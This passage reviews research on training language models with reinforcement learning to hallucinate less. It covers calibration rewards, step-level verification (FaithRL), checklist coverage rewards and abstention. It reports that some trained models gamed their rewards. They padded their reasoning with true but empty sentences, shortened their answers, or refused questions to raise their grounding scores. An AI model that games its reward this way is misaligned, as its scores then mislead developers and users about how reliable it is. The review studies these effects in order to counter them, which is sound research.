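Well-calibrated confidence isn't always useful. The successful model's average Brier penalty was 0.22, close to the 0.23 it would have got by stating 34% for every answer. That may be the best anyone could do on this task, but a user couldn't tell which answers to trust if they all came with the same 34%.

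This reward also doesn't directly discourage false answers. A wrong guess at 0% confidence isn't penalised, so the model may produce as many falsehoods as before, with more accurate confidence scores. Someone still has to use those scores to filter the answers. Gui and colleagues tried this by converting every answer below 50% confidence into a refusal, but the result was worse than with no training, and 39.1% of Llama's answers were false. However, they trained with 1 − (q − c)², which leaves out the separate reward for being correct. An answer that is sure to be wrong then earns the full reward if the model gives it 0% confidence, so their result isn't a fair test of the original method.

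### Rewarding each step

Because a reward for the final answer also reinforces any false steps that led to it, some researchers check each sentence of the reasoning.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, first compared six reasoning models with six ordinary ones and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave truthful answers 45.2% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3.

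Hu and colleagues' survey cites this work as evidence that RL often raises hallucination even after SFT, but the comparison can't show that. Four of the six reasoning models had learned by imitating R1's outputs, and the other two were finished products that differed from their comparison models in more than RL. Some scores also look like formatting failures, as in Huan and colleagues' tests. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored only 11.6% on a two-way choice taken from HaluEval, where random guessing would score about 50%.

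Li and Ng also argue that RL has to keep a model's outputs varied to discover correct answers, and that this variety makes hallucination more likely. This theory is hard to reconcile with the entropy collapse that other teams have measured during RL. Li and Ng's analysis of 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong is more useful. Most of R1's errors came from a mistaken step in its reasoning, and their remedy targets such steps.

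The remedy uses a small checking model to compare each sentence with a passage of evidence. If an answer has an advantage of +1, sentences that the passage supports keep +1, and sentences that it contradicts get −1. If the answer has an advantage of −1, supported sentences get +1. Neutral sentences, such as "Wait", keep the answer's advantage. Training can therefore reinforce true statements even when they appear in a wrong answer.

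| Score (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, before | After | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 35.7 | 75.5 | 33.1 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 38.2 | 58.4 | 26.4 | 41.1 |
| HaluEval, two-way choice | 48.0 | 83.0 | 36.7 | 67.1 |
| HalluQA (Chinese) | 39.5 | 52.0 | 12.2 | 42.0 |

The training data contained about 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 factual questions, so ordinary RL on maths probably produced much of the gain on MATH500. But when Li and Ng ran plain GRPO on the same mixture, it did worse on both MATH500 and HaluEval, so their method accounts for some of the improvement. Part of the HaluEval gain may still come from learning to state a choice in the right format. The balance of the data also mattered, since raising the number of factual questions to 8,000 lowered maths accuracy.

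Other teams got weaker results from the method. When Gui and colleagues ran the official code, Llama gave fewer false answers than with plain GRPO (11.8% against 16.1%) but also fewer correct ones (73.0% against 80.7%). Qwen did worse than before training, with 66.0% correct and 18.3% false. These researchers were promoting a rival method, so they may not have got the best possible results from the older one.

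FaithRL also checks steps, but it filters updates instead of reversing them. It makes only the supported steps more likely when an answer has a positive advantage, and only the unsupported steps less likely when the advantage is negative. Gui and colleagues tested FaithRL's two parts separately on Qwen. Plain GRPO gave 14.4% false answers and 82.8% correct ones. The outcome reward alone cut false answers to 8.8%, but correct answers fell to 79.8%. The step filter alone gave 12.0% false and 77.8% correct. Using both gave 7.3% false and 82.4% correct, which avoided nearly all of the loss in correct answers.

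The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during Qwen's training, while neither plain GRPO nor the three-way reward improved it much. Checking the steps added 13.7% to the GPU time. A bigger obstacle is that the method needs training questions with a known chain of evidence, which most real questions don't have.

### True steps that add nothing

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, also call their method FaithRL, although it works differently. They trained three small reasoning models to answer questions about a supplied passage, and used ordinary RL (plain GRPO) as a control. After the control training, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's answers that the passage supported fell from 90.1% to 81.8%, while its accuracy score barely changed (69.3 to 69.9). The share fell only slightly in Qwen3-0.6B, from 81.3% to 80.0%. It rose from 66.2% to 77.3% in a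 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, but that model's chains of thought became less faithful to the passage.

False reasoning steps can matter even when the final answer is right. Nie and colleagues had another model write new questions based on false steps from correctly answered problems. The distilled model gave unsupported answers to 59% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B did so for 49%. These figures overstate the usual risk because the researchers kept whichever of five candidate questions caused the most errors.

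The method rewards supported sentences when the final answer is correct. If it finds an unsupported sentence, it also cuts the reasoning chain just before that sentence and has the model continue again from there, so that training can compare the two continuations. After training, 91.5% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were supported, and its accuracy score was 73.7.

The models exploited the step reward by writing sentences that were true but added nothing. Nie and colleagues responded with a penalty that grows each time a sentence closely repeats the same earlier one. In the distilled model, removing this penalty lowered the share of supported answers from 79.8% to 77.9% and accuracy from 62.3 to 61.1, so the penalty helped only modestly. With the full method, Qwen3-1.7B wrote about an eighth as many tokens as under plain GRPO, and training took 29 GPU-hours instead of 36.

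### Long answers that become too short

A long answer may contain dozens of claims and has no single correct form. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two existing reasoning models on a mixture of short and long questions. Short answers earned 1 point for being correct, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for being wrong. A quarter of the maths problems had no solution.

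A language model judge split each long answer into claims and checked them against a reference. The answer earned 1 point if the reference supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for bad formatting and up to 0.2 for giving too little information. The table gives results for the version in which the judge also checked a summary of the chain of thought. FACTS Grounding tests long answers about a supplied document.

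| | MiMo-7B-RL, before | After | Qwen3-4B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, right (%) | 36.5 | 45.9 | 33.7 | 45.4 |
| TriviaQA, wrong (%) | 61.5 | 27.9 | 65.9 | 28.9 |
| SimpleQA, right (%) | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| SimpleQA, wrong (%) | 51.1 | 14.2 | 70.6 | 13.0 |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 49.2 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2025 (%) | 39.2 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| FACTS Grounding, claims per answer | 14.2 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
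| FACTS Grounding, claims without support (%) | 14.8 | 6.0 | 16.4 | 6.9 |

The share of short questions answered falsely fell by more than half without a clear loss in maths. MiMo became much better at maths, and Qwen's loss on AIME 2025 was less than one problem in 30. But when the judge ignored the reasoning, Qwen lost 6 to 8 points on each of the two AIME tests. Wang and colleagues suspect that their maths problems were lower in quality than those in Qwen's original training.

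The large effect of a 0.1 bonus may seem odd, since abstaining raises the expected reward only when the model has less than a 10% chance of being right. The effect may be large because GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. On questions the model never gets right, this division cancels out the size of the bonus, just as it can cancel out the size of a penalty, so 0.1 works as well as 1.

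Wang and colleagues found that MiMo learned to decline much faster than it learned to answer. Its rate of false answers on TriviaQA dropped sharply in the first 40 training steps, and its accuracy began to climb only after that. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly changed, and about 88% of the answers Qwen still gave were wrong. Training had mostly made Qwen guess less often on SimpleQA, without giving it the missing facts.

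Scores on long answers improved partly because the answers got shorter. On FACTS Grounding, training cut the supported claims in MiMo's average answer from about 12.1 to 5.1 and the unsupported ones from about 2.1 to 0.3, a loss of roughly four supported claims for every unsupported claim avoided. Refusals also inflate some of the scores, because an answer with no claims counts as fully correct. On FActScore, which asks for short biographies, the share of Qwen's answers with no false claim rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the questions.

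The penalty for uninformative answers was too weak, so the team tried two alternatives. The first rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's. This barely increased the number of claims, possibly because the judge penalised the original model's many errors. The second rewarded the model for making as many claims as the original did. It lengthened the answers but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests.

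### Paying for what an answer should contain

The same team tried a more specific measure of content in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026). Language models wrote a checklist of required and optional points for each question. An answer's coverage score is 0.8 for covering all the required points, plus up to 0.2 for the optional ones. The team trained two models with different combinations of grounding (1 if every sentence is supported, 0 otherwise) and coverage. The mixed reward in the table is 0.5 × grounding + 0.4 × coverage, plus 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's.

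| Model and reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence (%) | Checklist coverage (%) | Claims per answer | CL-bench, new checklist tasks (%) | Creative writing, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Grounding only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| Coverage only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 15.9 | 37.6 |
| Mixed | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 13.6 | 29.2 |
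| R1-distilled Llama 8B, untrained | 20.6 | 36.4 | 19.4 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Grounding only | 51.2 | 16.3 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Coverage only | 14.9 | 52.8 | 34.5 | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| Mixed | 38.2 | 46.1 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 5.8 |

Training on any single reward improved what it measured and worsened what it left out, as one would expect from over-optimisation. When rewarded for grounding alone, the Llama model shortened its answers within a few steps, and the team had to add a penalty for very short ones. The mixed reward improved both models on every measure of quality, but it improved grounding less than the strict reward did. Qwen gained 6 points on grounding with the mixed reward, compared with 20 with the strict one.

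The combined reward still favours caution. A fully supported answer that covers none of the checklist scores 0.5. A complete answer with one unsupported sentence can at best match that score, and only if it covers every optional point and the judge prefers it. Coverage probably improved because, when answers with the same grounding score are compared, covering more points always raises the reward.

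### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Whether a model declines to answer can depend on the exact prompt. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues (2025) included an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate in only half of the training prompts. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, which is easy for a developer to do. But the result suggests that the model had learned to follow an instruction about declining rather than a general habit of checking whether it knew the answer.

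FaithRL carried over better between similar tasks. Gui and colleagues trained a model on one dataset of document questions, and it also gave fewer false answers on the other two. On the GSM8K maths problems, the FaithRL model scored 14.6 points higher than one trained with plain GRPO on the same document questions. That comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so FaithRL may have improved the model's maths or only damaged it less than GRPO did.

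Rewarding grounding alone made performance worse elsewhere, as the last two columns of the table above show. The mixed reward avoided that, but when Qwen had to write biographies from memory, the share of answers with every sentence supported fell from about 10% to below 1% under every reward. *From Refuse to Richness* treats all these scores as near zero and attributes them to the model's lack of knowledge, which doesn't explain why the untrained model did better. The earlier paper had reported large gains on similar biographies, but there the model could score by refusing to answer. The later rewards penalised very short answers, which may have discouraged refusals.

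### Are the remaining errors harder to notice?

A lower error rate helps less if the remaining errors are the ones people miss. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that answer questions about images. They had volunteers look for false statements and separated obvious errors from elusive ones, which people often missed or took a long time to find.

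RL that rewarded only accuracy reduced one model's error rate on the obvious items from 46.6% to 19.4%, but on the elusive items only from 67.3% to 43.2%, so elusive items made up a larger share of the remaining errors. Pang and colleagues then penalised wrong answers more heavily on items that fewer volunteers had judged correctly. The error rate on elusive items fell further, to 34.9%, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 77.3% to 79.0%. In a blind test, people also found this model's errors easier to detect than the untrained model's. The method needs human judgements for its training items, and nobody seems to have tried it on long text answers, where checking takes much more effort than looking at a picture.

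### What a falling rate reveals about the remedy

Hallucination rates have also fallen in some frontier developers' models, which shows that hallucination can be reduced in large models. Published rates don't identify the cause. GPT-6 Astra achieved a lower rate on AA-Omniscience without losing accuracy, which could have come from an error penalty, SFT on well-chosen refusals, or either of these combined with better knowledge.

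A developer could settle this question by publishing its reward rule and the results for two copies of a model, one trained with the rule and one without. The results would need to include correct answers, false answers and wrong refusals, since one can fall while another rises. They would also need to cover prompts that don't mention declining, because a model could score well on a benchmark whose instructions allow "I don't know" and still guess when an ordinary user asks the same question.
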